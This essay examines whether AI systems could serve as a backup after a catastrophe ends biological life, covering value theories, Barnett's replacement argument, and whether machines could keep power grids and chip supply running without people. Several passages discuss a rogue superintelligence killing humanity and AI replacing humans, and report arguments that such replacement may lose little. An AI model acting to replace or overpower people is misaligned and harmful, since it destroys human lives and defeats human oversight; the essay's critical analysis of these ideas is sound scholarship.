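# Whether a catastrophe that ends biological life would also rule out artificial successors

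## The argument for hurrying and the two replies to it

An artificial successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that carries on after biological sentience on Earth has ended. Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that machines might take over from living things, as did the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1994. According to *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024), both thought such a replacement could be desirable under certain conditions.

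A more recent version treats successors as a backup. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider a case in which climate change or an incurable virus has brought humanity close to extinction. They propose humanoid robots that learn to reproduce human traits and so pass on at least part of what is valuable about people. Erler calls this an insurance policy. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, accept the comparison and add that they want the policy to supplement efforts to prevent extinction, not replace them.

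Artificial successors can serve as a backup only if they exist before the catastrophe. Lavazza and Vilaça have a slow threat in mind, because a massive nuclear war would leave no time to act unless people had prepared in advance. They do not call for a rush, but a reader who likes the idea of a backup and fears a sudden catastrophe will want it ready early.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argues explicitly for hurrying. The commenter supposes that some unknown line of development leads to human extinction, while a separate line leads to self-replicating robots that can spread through space. Nobody can slow the dangerous line because nobody knows which one it is, so the commenter concludes that the best strategy is to finish the robots first. This assumes that the two lines are independent, so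 that speeding up one does not affect the other. A forum post, *In order to greatly reduce X-risk, design self-replicating spacecraft without AGI*, makes a related proposal, and its title excludes AGI, a machine as capable as a person across most tasks. The machines in such proposals may not be minds, which matters a good deal if the aim is to save sentience.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers lays out the whole case for hurrying. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

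1. A catastrophe could end all biological sentience on Earth, and it could come before any artificial successor exists.
2. Artificial successors, once they exist, would survive that catastrophe.
3. Their survival would save something of great value.
4. The sooner they exist, the smaller the chance that the catastrophe comes first.
5. Hurrying would not add as much danger as it removes.

Therefore people should build artificial successors soon.

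In conversation, people usually shorten the argument to premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion. But if a catastrophe is possible and machines would survive it, it follows only that machines might be worth having at some point. To conclude that they are worth having soon, we also need premise 4 and, because hurrying has drawbacks, premise 5. Erler raises two of these drawbacks: the effort that goes into successors might do more good if it went into preventing extinction, and AI might itself cause an extinction.

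Bostrom (2026) makes a different argument for speed that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The patients are existing people, and the benefit is longer and better lives for them. According to a note at the head of the online version, he left out the impersonal question of which date would minimise existential risk. His argument does not depend on whether machines could outlast humanity.

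### The catastrophe in premise 1

A disaster on this scale is usually called an existential catastrophe, and the usual definition goes back to Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and calls existential only those that are both global and terminal. An existential risk is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and an existential catastrophe is that outcome.

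This wording does not mention humans, but the paper's next sentence describes an existential risk as one that imperils humankind as a whole. The two descriptions cover much the same events as long as humans are the only intelligent life on Earth that could build a civilisation. They no longer match once machines could build one too. Bostrom's own list already contains an example of the problem. Under "bangs", his heading for sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct, he includes a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone, although the superintelligence is itself intelligent and comes from Earth.

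Premise 1 differs from both descriptions because it concerns sentience. A plague that killed every human but spared other mammals would leave many creatures that can feel pain and pleasure. Lavazza and Vilaça make this distinction in a footnote, where they say that if sentient animals outlived us, their lives would still hold some value and their descendants might become self-conscious. Machines could produce the opposite case, in which a system that designs power stations but feels nothing keeps intelligence going after sentience has ended.

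The standard tool for estimating the likelihood of such a catastrophe is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999, and the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. The chance of catastrophe within a century is therefore roughly 10%. Over a thousand years it is about 63%, which is less than the 100% you would get by adding up the yearly risks, because each year's risk applies only if the world has lasted that long.

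Cumulative risk, *H*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is about 2.718. A small risk that never goes away can therefore be worse in the long run than a larger one that fades. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year for ever, *H* would grow without limit and the chance of lasting survival would fall to zero. If it started at 0.1% a year but halved every century, the centuries would add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to *H*, for a total of 0.2, and the chance of lasting survival would be about 82%.

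Some writers work with the probability itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, and examines whether this risk would be lowest if superintelligence arrived early or late. In the notation above, that probability is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), which rises whenever *H* rises, so the safer of two futures is the same by either measure.

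Actual estimates are matters of judgement. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of a 1 in 6 chance that humanity will be destroyed within the next century. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of about 0.18% a year. The chance relevant to premise 1 is at most Ord's figure and probably well below it, because the end of all biological sentience would include the end of humanity, but humanity could die out while other sentient animals survived. The source of the danger also matters. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) notes that natural extinction risk is small and that progress itself seems to be introducing larger, human-made risks.

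Telescopes can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation around any of them. So something must make it very hard for a lifeless planet to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle the Great Filter in 1998. It may be one nearly impossible step or several hard ones.

An early filter lies before our present stage of development. Perhaps life almost never starts or almost never gets beyond simple cells, and our ancestors were lucky enough to do both. A late filter lies ahead of us, which would mean that civilisations like ours arise fairly often but nearly all fail to spread. *Superintelligence 27* argues that if the filter is late, waiting at our present stage may be much more dangerous than it looks.

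The filter can also lie partly in our past and partly in our future. Wilman and colleagues describe a calculation by Hanson with eleven factors, each set at 1%: nine hard steps in biological evolution, one for a suitable star and planet, and one for a civilisation not destroying itself. Their product is 10⁻²², which is small enough to explain the silence on its own. In this example, ten of the factors are behind us, but the eleventh still gives a civilisation like ours a 99% chance of destroying itself, so a mostly early filter doesn't guarantee safety. All of this bears on premise 1. The silence may also bear on premise 2, since machines that spread through space ought to be about as visible as their makers.

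### The two replies

The common-cause reply challenges premise 2. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event disables several systems at once, including systems meant to back each other up. The event that ends biological life might disable the machines too. In a scenario described in an article in The Conversation, states hand more and more military power to competing autonomous systems, and the resulting war destroys the whole civilisation, "including the AI systems themselves". An opinion piece in Scientific American argues instead that technological relics could survive longer than biological creatures, and that AI systems might even outlast stars. Both claims can be true, since a probe in deep space might last a very long time while a data centre on Earth fails soon after its power station does. Durability also differs from self-sufficiency, which is the ability of an AI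 population to maintain itself and grow without human labour.

The shared cause could also be a rogue superintelligence. Erler points out that, having killed off humanity, it might well block the successors too, because they would need computing resources that it could use itself. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a large enough network of successors, if ready in time, might be able to stop the rogue system. Erler answers that machines able to do that should have been able to prevent the extinction in the first place, in which case there would have been little need for a backup.

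Suppose a student keeps a thesis on a laptop and a copy on a disk in the same desk, and a house fire destroys both. The student was right to make the copy early, because a fire could have come on any night, but the disk was kept where the same fire could destroy it. In terms of the argument, premise 4 held and premise 2 failed. The disk would have saved the thesis if the laptop had merely broken, so the strength of the common-cause reply depends on the kind of accident being considered.

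The timing reply is an objection to premise 4, not premise 2. If the world must take a risk at some point, and the risk is equally large whenever the world takes it, then taking it earlier does not reduce it. For example, a patient might need an operation that carries a 1 in 100 chance of death in any month, and want to leave a will. A will survives the person who signs it, so there is no common-cause problem. But rushing to the lawyer this week achieves nothing that a visit next month would not, provided the patient signs before the operation. In this case premise 2 holds but premise 4 fails.

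The argument needs both premises, so a critic can defeat it by completely refuting either one, but is more likely to refute one only partly. For example, if machines would survive one in four of the catastrophes that could end biological sentience, the backup would still have some value, though much less than its advocates suppose.

The phrase "does not depend on date" also makes the timing reply ambiguous. Suppose that instead of facing an operation, the patient has a weak heart, with the same small chance of death every week. No week is worse than another, so this risk does not depend on the date either. But each week the patient delays making a will is another week in which they may die without one, which is a reason to hurry. The timing reply therefore works for the operation but not for the weak heart. The phrase can also mean that the catastrophe has a fixed date whatever people do,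 which Forethought contrasts with an end that comes sooner when progress comes sooner. The reply can't be judged until the person making it says which meaning they intend.

### The order of the questions

The first question is what counts as a loss, because machines could serve as a backup only if a world of machines had value. The second is whether machines could keep going without people, since even a catastrophe that left every computer intact would end them if nobody remained to run the power stations. One can then take the catastrophes one at a time and ask which of them the machines would survive. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations provides a separate check on those answers, though how strong that evidence is remains its own question. The next question is which risks build up while the world waits, which come with a particular step, and which arrive at times that depend on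 neither. With these questions answered, one can compare the benefits of hurrying with its harms.

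## Deciding which losses count

Since premise 1 concerns all biological sentience, the death of every human being would not be enough to satisfy it. Four outcomes need separating:

1. Humans die out, but other animals live.
2. All sentient animals die, but microbes live.
3. All life on Earth dies.
4. Life and machines both end.

All the cases except the first satisfy premise 1. If microbes feel nothing, their death ends no experience, but it removes the organisms from which animals could evolve again. Machines might or might not keep running in each of the first three cases. Anyone who makes the common-cause reply expects the fourth case.

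Nobody knows exactly which beings are sentient, so after a catastrophe it could be hard to say whether any sentient life had survived. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, cite an estimate by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that cows are 80% likely to be conscious. They also put the number of insects and spiders at between 100 million and 10 billion times the number of humans. If insects can feel at all, a disaster that killed every mammal, bird and fish would leave most of the world's sentient individuals alive.

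### Terminal and final extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes several meanings of "extinction". Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears for good. Final extinction happens when it also leaves no successor. Normative extinction happens when we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

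Torres's example is an AI that kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The extinction is terminal because our species is gone, but it isn't final because the AI survives. Torres also counts it as a normative extinction, since a successor that only makes paperclips is a poor heir. In these terms, a backup is a plan to make an otherwise final extinction merely terminal, and it is worth little if the extinction is also normative.

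Some philosophers include successors in the definition of humanity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to cover any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On this definition, humanity would survive even if an AI of that kind killed all of us. Torres remarks that this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) points out that two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even if one wants to preserve our species and the other wants to replace it. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the meanings of that word, traces such differences to what people value about humans.

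### Another intelligent species

Torres describes a successor as anything that comes after us, which would include an animal whose descendants developed engineering long after humans died out. If such an animal were likely to appear, human extinction would interrupt civilisation on Earth rather than end it, and a machine backup would save less.

The case for a second civilisation rests partly on complex life's record of recovering from disasters. Vertebrates have survived every mass extinction since they colonised the land about 370 million years ago, including the worst, the end-Permian. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) adds that intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals, so another species could develop a technological society, perhaps a longer-lived one than ours. In a debate with the biologist Ernst Mayr, presented in *Ernst Mayr and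 Carl Sagan debate about the probability of intelligent life* (2010), the astronomer Carl Sagan made the related point that such a species need not look like us. It only has to be able to build and operate a radio telescope, and although each evolutionary path to such a creature may be improbable, there may be many paths.

*Paleontological Tests* (2007) disagrees, comparing the optimists' picture to *Planet of the Apes*, where other species are ready to fill the niche for human-like intelligence. The fossil record shows no sign of this, and extinct species do not evolve a second time. On this view, which goes back to a 1964 paper by the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson, humans are a quirk of one particular history. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) concedes that only one of the billions of species that have ever lived has developed detectable technology, although nearly all of them have evolved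 some level of intelligence.

Only one species in billions has human-like intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) suggests that it may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that humans then dominated the niche and drove the others to extinction. If the first species to evolve it always shuts out the rest, we would see only one, however easy the step was. But this explains only the recent past. For hundreds of millions of years before us, animals with brains lived on land with no such species to shut them out, and none left any trace of a civilisation. Sagan granted that Earth went almost four billion years without one.

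*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) describes a simple model in which intelligence takes about 100 million years to develop and a mass extinction restarts the process, so a planet needs at least one undisturbed stretch of that length. Suppose Earth stays fit for complex life for another 500 million years, or five such stretches, and mass extinctions strike at random once every 100 million years on average, roughly their pace over the past half-billion years. Each stretch then has a 37% chance (*e*^(−1)) of passing undisturbed, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%.

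That figure is much too optimistic, because it depends on the assumption that an undisturbed biosphere will produce intelligence. If only one undisturbed stretch in a hundred did so, the 90% would fall to about 2%. The assumption that a catastrophe resets the clock is also doubtful. The asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, so under this model humans should not have evolved yet. Some biologists think that moderate disturbance helps, and that mammals flourished only because the dinosaurs had gone.

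So there is a real but unknown chance of a second civilisation if mammals and birds survive. If only microbes survive, the chance is far smaller, because evolution took almost four billion years to get from microbes to a species that built radio telescopes, and Earth may not have that long left. A new intelligent species might also destroy itself, as its predecessor did. *Gaia as Solaris* (2022) raises the possibility that human-type intelligence is harmful in the long run, but attributes the harm to the aggression, territoriality and tribal loyalty that accompanied it in humans, which another lineage might lack.

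So a natural replacement is most likely in the first outcome, where other animals survive. In the outcomes that premise 1 describes, a natural replacement is unlikely, so an artificial successor would add more.

### What a successor could make good

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct are the only bad things about extinction. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad as well. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most still regard a violent end as terrible.

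The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a further loss. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger because, as Torres explains, only the death of the last people rules out all future ones. Sagan estimated that there might be 500 trillion future people, assuming that humanity lasts 10 million years with about five billion people alive at any time, each living for a hundred years.

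Premise 3 depends on some kind of further-loss view. If only deaths and suffering matter, having a successor does nothing for the victims, because a machine cannot bring anyone back to life. It would be good for any sentient machines that already existed to be spared, but that is no reason to build them. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and could reject the argument for hurrying at premise 3 without disputing its claims about timing or durability.

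For everyone else, the answer depends on which further loss they have in mind. Torres lists several, including the happy lives that nobody will live, unfinished work such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, art that decays when nobody looks after it, and the loss of what may be the only moral agents anywhere. Machines without feelings could finish the theory and look after the art, but they could not live the happy lives.

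### Barnett's replacement argument

Matthew Barnett, who favours speeding up AI, thinks that much of the worry about extinction by AI overlooks the fact that the AI would survive. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, starts from Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, since a civilisation that spread through space might eventually contain more than 10²³ lives. Barnett accepts this reasoning for a giant asteroid, which would leave a lifeless or barely habitable planet. But an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, which could spread through space in place of ours. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the 10²³ future lives would not be lost, because AIs would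 live them instead of humans.

Barnett has argued elsewhere that the usual case for delaying AI rests on a preference for the human species as a category. Its supporters say that delay would maximise welfare, but an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human welfare to equal welfare in machines. Barnett compares replacement by AI with the way each human generation gives way to the next. The comparison is strained because human generations do not normally replace each other by killing, though he agrees that killing humans to replace them would be terrible.

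Barnett leaves the far future out of the comparison and weighs the risk of extinction against the lives that faster medical progress might save. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime of diseases and ageing that AI might have cured. That number looks high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade. His conclusion still holds with the lower number. One percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents as long as AI would have prevented about one in seven of the 600 million. The calculation depends on leaving out future generations, which is legitimate only if the replacement argument works.

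The replacement argument also assumes that the AI survives. A commenter objected that people might misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. If an engineered pandemic killed everyone now, AI would also stop running once the power stations failed. In Torres's terms, that extinction would be final as well as terminal, and Barnett's contrast with the asteroid would largely disappear. Barnett's argument applies to a later and more capable AI, which a backup would also require.

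### Whether the successor would be sentient

The most common objection to Barnett is that the machines might feel nothing. Bostrom calls such a world a Disneyland without children, full of marvels that nobody is there to enjoy. Barnett replies that the objection assumes, without justification, that biology has some special quality computers cannot reproduce. Many of his readers are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. They therefore accept that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious.

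This shows that machine sentience is possible, but not that the particular machines we build will have it. Barnett imagines a critic who gives AI a 70% chance of being conscious and concludes that humans are the safer choice. He answers that AI might also turn out to be more conscious than we are. That could raise the expected value of a machine future, but the machines might still not be conscious. Machines built to similar designs would probably all be sentient or all not, so a backup with a 70% chance of sentience has a 30% chance of preserving none.

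Lavazza and Vilaça set a lower bar, requiring only that our heirs be sentient *or* rational. They suggest that even unconscious heirs could preserve human knowledge as a gift to any extraterrestrials who came to Earth. Someone who values knowledge could reasonably hope for this, but unconscious heirs wouldn't help a person who wants a backup in order to save sentience.

### Whether its aims would be any good

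A sentient successor might still fill the world with things of no value. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) blames this fear largely on the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. (An unaligned AI is one that doesn't try to do what its makers want.) In the comments under the paper, he argues that most humans are not utilitarians. He adds that unaligned AIs may well care about consciousness, since it doesn't seem to be rare, and that they will probably share our moral concepts, if not our exact preferences, because developers will train them on human data. He concludes that unaligned AIs could be more utilitarian than people.

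His critics there doubt that shared concepts are enough. One expects nearly all future value to come from agents who deliberately set out to create it, so the number of such agents and what they think is good matter most. Barnett answers that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much happiness as one that acts out of altruism. The critic replies that selfish agents would create far fewer new happy beings. Another commenter offers a toy model with a million possible sets of values, all built from humanity's moral concepts. Humans hold one random sample and AIs hold another, but you know the human sample includes your own set. If humans hold 1,000 sets with equal influence, yours gets a thousandth of the future under human control and, on average, a millionth under AI control. The gap shrinks if values close to yours would produce a world you liked nearly as much.

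The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett's 2024 essay quotes, tried to say which unaligned AIs we should be happy to hand the world to. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and a future with aligned AI scores 1, a good successor must score at least 0.9. He guesses that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, though he says further thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. He therefore expects a typical unaligned AI to score well below 0.9.

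Christiano separates two questions that people sympathetic to machines tend to confuse: whether an AI's own welfare matters, and whether the world would be better if the AI got what it wants. He says people picture AIs as our children, when they might be just as much like an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some equivalent of profit. He does think the world would be better if some unaligned AIs got what they want. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of Earth and then takes over from us. Its values would have developed in much the same way as ours. Even so, he would much rather build aligned AI, because that gives people more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

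Christiano's standard is stricter than necessary for a backup. He asks what would justify giving up a 90% chance of a good future. A backup takes over only after biological sentience has ended, when the alternative is a world with nobody in it, so the successor's world would only need to be better than an empty one.

Some successors might fail even that test. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of worker robots that could feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way of controlling them, and that would be worse than an empty planet. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents may care about what we care about, or about things we are neutral towards, but are very unlikely to value exactly what we think bad. However, they also warn that most of the expected harm in the future comes from agents who are indifferent or malicious. We can't count on intelligence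 to produce good aims either. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* rejects the argument that a superintelligence would have to have morally adequate goals because moral reasoning and intelligence must go together.

### The people who die

Even a wonderful successor would not make it acceptable to kill eight billion people. Barnett and Torres agree on this, though they disagree about almost everything else. The objection counts heavily against letting AI replace us by force. It matters less for a backup against some other catastrophe, which would kill those people whether or not the backup existed. It also matters for premise 5, because hurrying to build successors might add to the danger.

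Some people would go further and defend the preference for humans that Barnett criticises. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. A parent who saves their own child first is also partial, and few people think that is a mistake. Handfield also thinks any impartial reasons for prolonging our species will probably eventually become reasons for ending it.

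### One event, three scores

Suppose a virus kills every human being but no other animals. The table uses invented numbers to show how much would be left on each view, if the future without the virus is worth 100 points. On the sentience view, humans account for 90 of those points and other animals for 10. The third view is an example of a theory on which only certain values count, in this case the growth of knowledge.

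| What survives besides animals | Only humans count | All sentience counts | Only knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Happy machines with no interest in science | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Unfeeling machines that continue human science | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The same virus kills the same number of people in every row. Someone who cares only about humans loses everything they care about whatever the machines do, so a backup is no use to them. On the other two views, a backup can save most of what matters, but each view needs a different machine. A project to preserve "what is valuable about humanity" could build the wrong machine without anyone noticing.

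The 10 points for animals are uncertain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that the average welfare of wild animals may well be negative, since most small animals die painfully soon after birth. In their model of a future in which people settle space and take animals with them, whether that future is good depends on how much each creature counts. Weighting creatures by their number of neurons makes it good overall, while weighting by the square root of that number makes it bad. The second method gives small animals far more weight, because a human has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee but counts only about 290 times as much. If wild animals' lives are bad on balance, the 10 points in the table should be negative, and the survival of animals would not make up for any of the loss of humanity.

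Human extinction would end everything of value only if nothing else has value and nothing else ever will. Parfit's comparison treats the death of the last human as the moment when all future value disappears, which makes it easy to equate the two losses. Someone who equates them overestimates the loss in the first outcome, where other animals survive, and so overestimates how much a backup would save.

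People can also slide the other way, from "something carries on" to "nothing important is lost". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024): "Biological extinction, that's not the point". He said that our understanding, our intelligence and, "if you will", our consciousness could go on without flesh-and-blood humans. Machines may well carry on our intelligence, but it is far less certain that they would carry on our consciousness. Even if they did, the people who had died would still have lost their lives.

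## Checking whether machines could carry on without people

Sutton's idea that intelligence could continue without biological humans depends on engineering as well as philosophy. If every human died tomorrow but every data centre, power station and chip factory were left intact, the machines would still begin to fail within hours, because keeping them running takes a great deal of human work.

### How long the power would last

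Electricity would probably fail first. One of the few detailed estimates comes from SDStaff Una's *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, written in answer to a reader's question. Una uses many months of experience in power-station control rooms to estimate how long each kind of North American plant would run unattended. The last column covers a slower disaster, in which operators have time to prepare and some stay at work.

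| Type of plant | If everyone vanishes at once | If operators have warning |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days of fuel, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | Most pipelines hold pressure for 1 to 3 days | Highly vulnerable, with little fuel stored on site |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | A year or more, until refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

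Coal plants do badly without people because they need constant attention. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' worth. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. If nobody responds, the plant eventually trips, shutting down and disconnecting from the grid.

A nuclear or hydroelectric plant could run for longer, but the grid around it would probably fail first. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) describes how one plant trips, voltage drops along the transmission lines, and automatic protection devices disconnect one section after another. In August 2003 a cascade like this shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though their operators were at work. Engineers kept an area of western New York running and later used it to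 restart the rest. SDStaff Una expects that with nobody to do that, there would be scattered blackouts within six hours, and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24.

These are one engineer's judgements, from a time when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth, and gas supplies much more, so a modern grid might last a few days instead of one. But no change of fuel seems likely to keep an unattended grid running for a year.

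Backup generators would keep data centres running for a short time. According to National Geographic, the diesel generators at places such as hospitals and military bases have a 40% failure rate, and most would stop within a day or two if nobody refilled the tanks and checked the oil. A microgrid, which is a small local network with its own solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls, would last longer. A good one might run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years, so an AI on such a site could still be running after the first week.

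A data centre would also have to stay cool. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a densely packed hall can overheat within minutes if its pumps and fans stop. The processors then shut themselves down to avoid damage. Some cooling systems evaporate water, which they may draw from a public supply that fails in a long blackout. A data centre with plenty of power could therefore still stop if it ran out of water or a pump wore out.

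People might not all die at once. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, considers a disaster that kills every crop but leaves infrastructure intact. Even in September, when US food stocks are at their lowest, careful rationing could feed the population for 21 to 22 months. A doomed society would then have almost two years to stockpile fuel and parts for its machines. The stockpile would delay the machines' failure, but they would still need to replace whatever wore out.

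### Worn-out chips and the industry behind them

A robot that can change a pump still needs a new pump to install. Batteries, bearings, fans and transformers also wear out, and different factories make them from materials from different mines. Processors would be the hardest parts to replace. Most AI runs on chips called GPUs, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts their lifespan at about five to seven years.

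Very large computing jobs are interrupted often because one fault can stop thousands of chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a best figure of 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs. It also reports that Meta had to restart a training run on 992 GPUs more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. Smaller jobs are interrupted far less. At the 3,000-GPU cluster's rate, each GPU has a failure about every 19 years, so a model running on eight GPUs would meet one about every two and a half years. A restart clears many such faults.

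Spare chips would help further. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. An AI that took over the world's existing chips could have far more spare capacity. If it ran a twentieth of them at a time and kept the rest switched off, chips that each last five years in use could last a century in total, provided idle chips did not age. In practice they would age, as would the circuit boards and storage drives around them, so a century is optimistic.

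After that, the machines would have to make new chips. AI Impacts describes the supply chain for advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key firms at each step and the steps spread around the world. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. If everyone died tomorrow, most of it would be lost.

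### What counts as self-sufficient

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed defining a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first, the AIs might make room for extra copies by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need more hardware. With anything like present technology, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes when materials ran short and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

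The definition depends on what AI is doing as well as what it could do. Suppose an AI knows how to maintain power stations, but people still do the work. If those people died, the AI might not have enough robots in the right places to take over. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or culture would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

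A backup population of machines could satisfy premise 2 without growing, as long as it replaced its losses. But this is only slightly easier than growing, because replacing losses for centuries requires nearly all the same mines and factories.

### Cotra and Lee on when it might happen

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She writes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, our "silicon descendants" could probably keep living and growing for centuries.

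Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is much more sceptical. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his 2026 exchange with Cotra, he puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's scepticism comes partly from reporting on earlier robots. Six years before the exchange, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks the causes were mundane, such as repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Self-driving cars followed a similar course. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard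 to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee points to the body, especially the hand. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the robots' brains are the bigger problem, in which case better software could make existing robots much more useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, mentioned that a robot might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

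Durability is a separate obstacle. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, and a cut finger heals. Lee contrasts this with a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Cotra asks whether, if robots were as good as human bodies and their production doubled every year, we should extrapolate that trend as we do for solar panels. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but he doesn't think repairability improves on a similar schedule. He expects that once a prototype has all the relevant human abilities, scaling up to between 100 million and a billion robots will take another 10 to 20 years.

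He also doubts that companies will want to automate the last of the work. A fixed robot that does 90% of a job is usually cheaper than a humanoid that does all of it, as long as someone can bring it the parts. Firms may therefore automate 95 to 99% of a task and hire a person for the rest. This could be very profitable and still leave the machines unable to carry on if people disappeared.

A similar dispute concerns the unwritten knowledge of chipmaking. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production can't keep up with demand. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and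 error.

Cotra's first answer works better for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable industries that supply them. When Collier raised this, she replied that general-purpose robots would do the work in those industries, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad course of training. Her ten-year forecast therefore relies heavily on general-purpose robotics, unless AI finds a way to do without robots.

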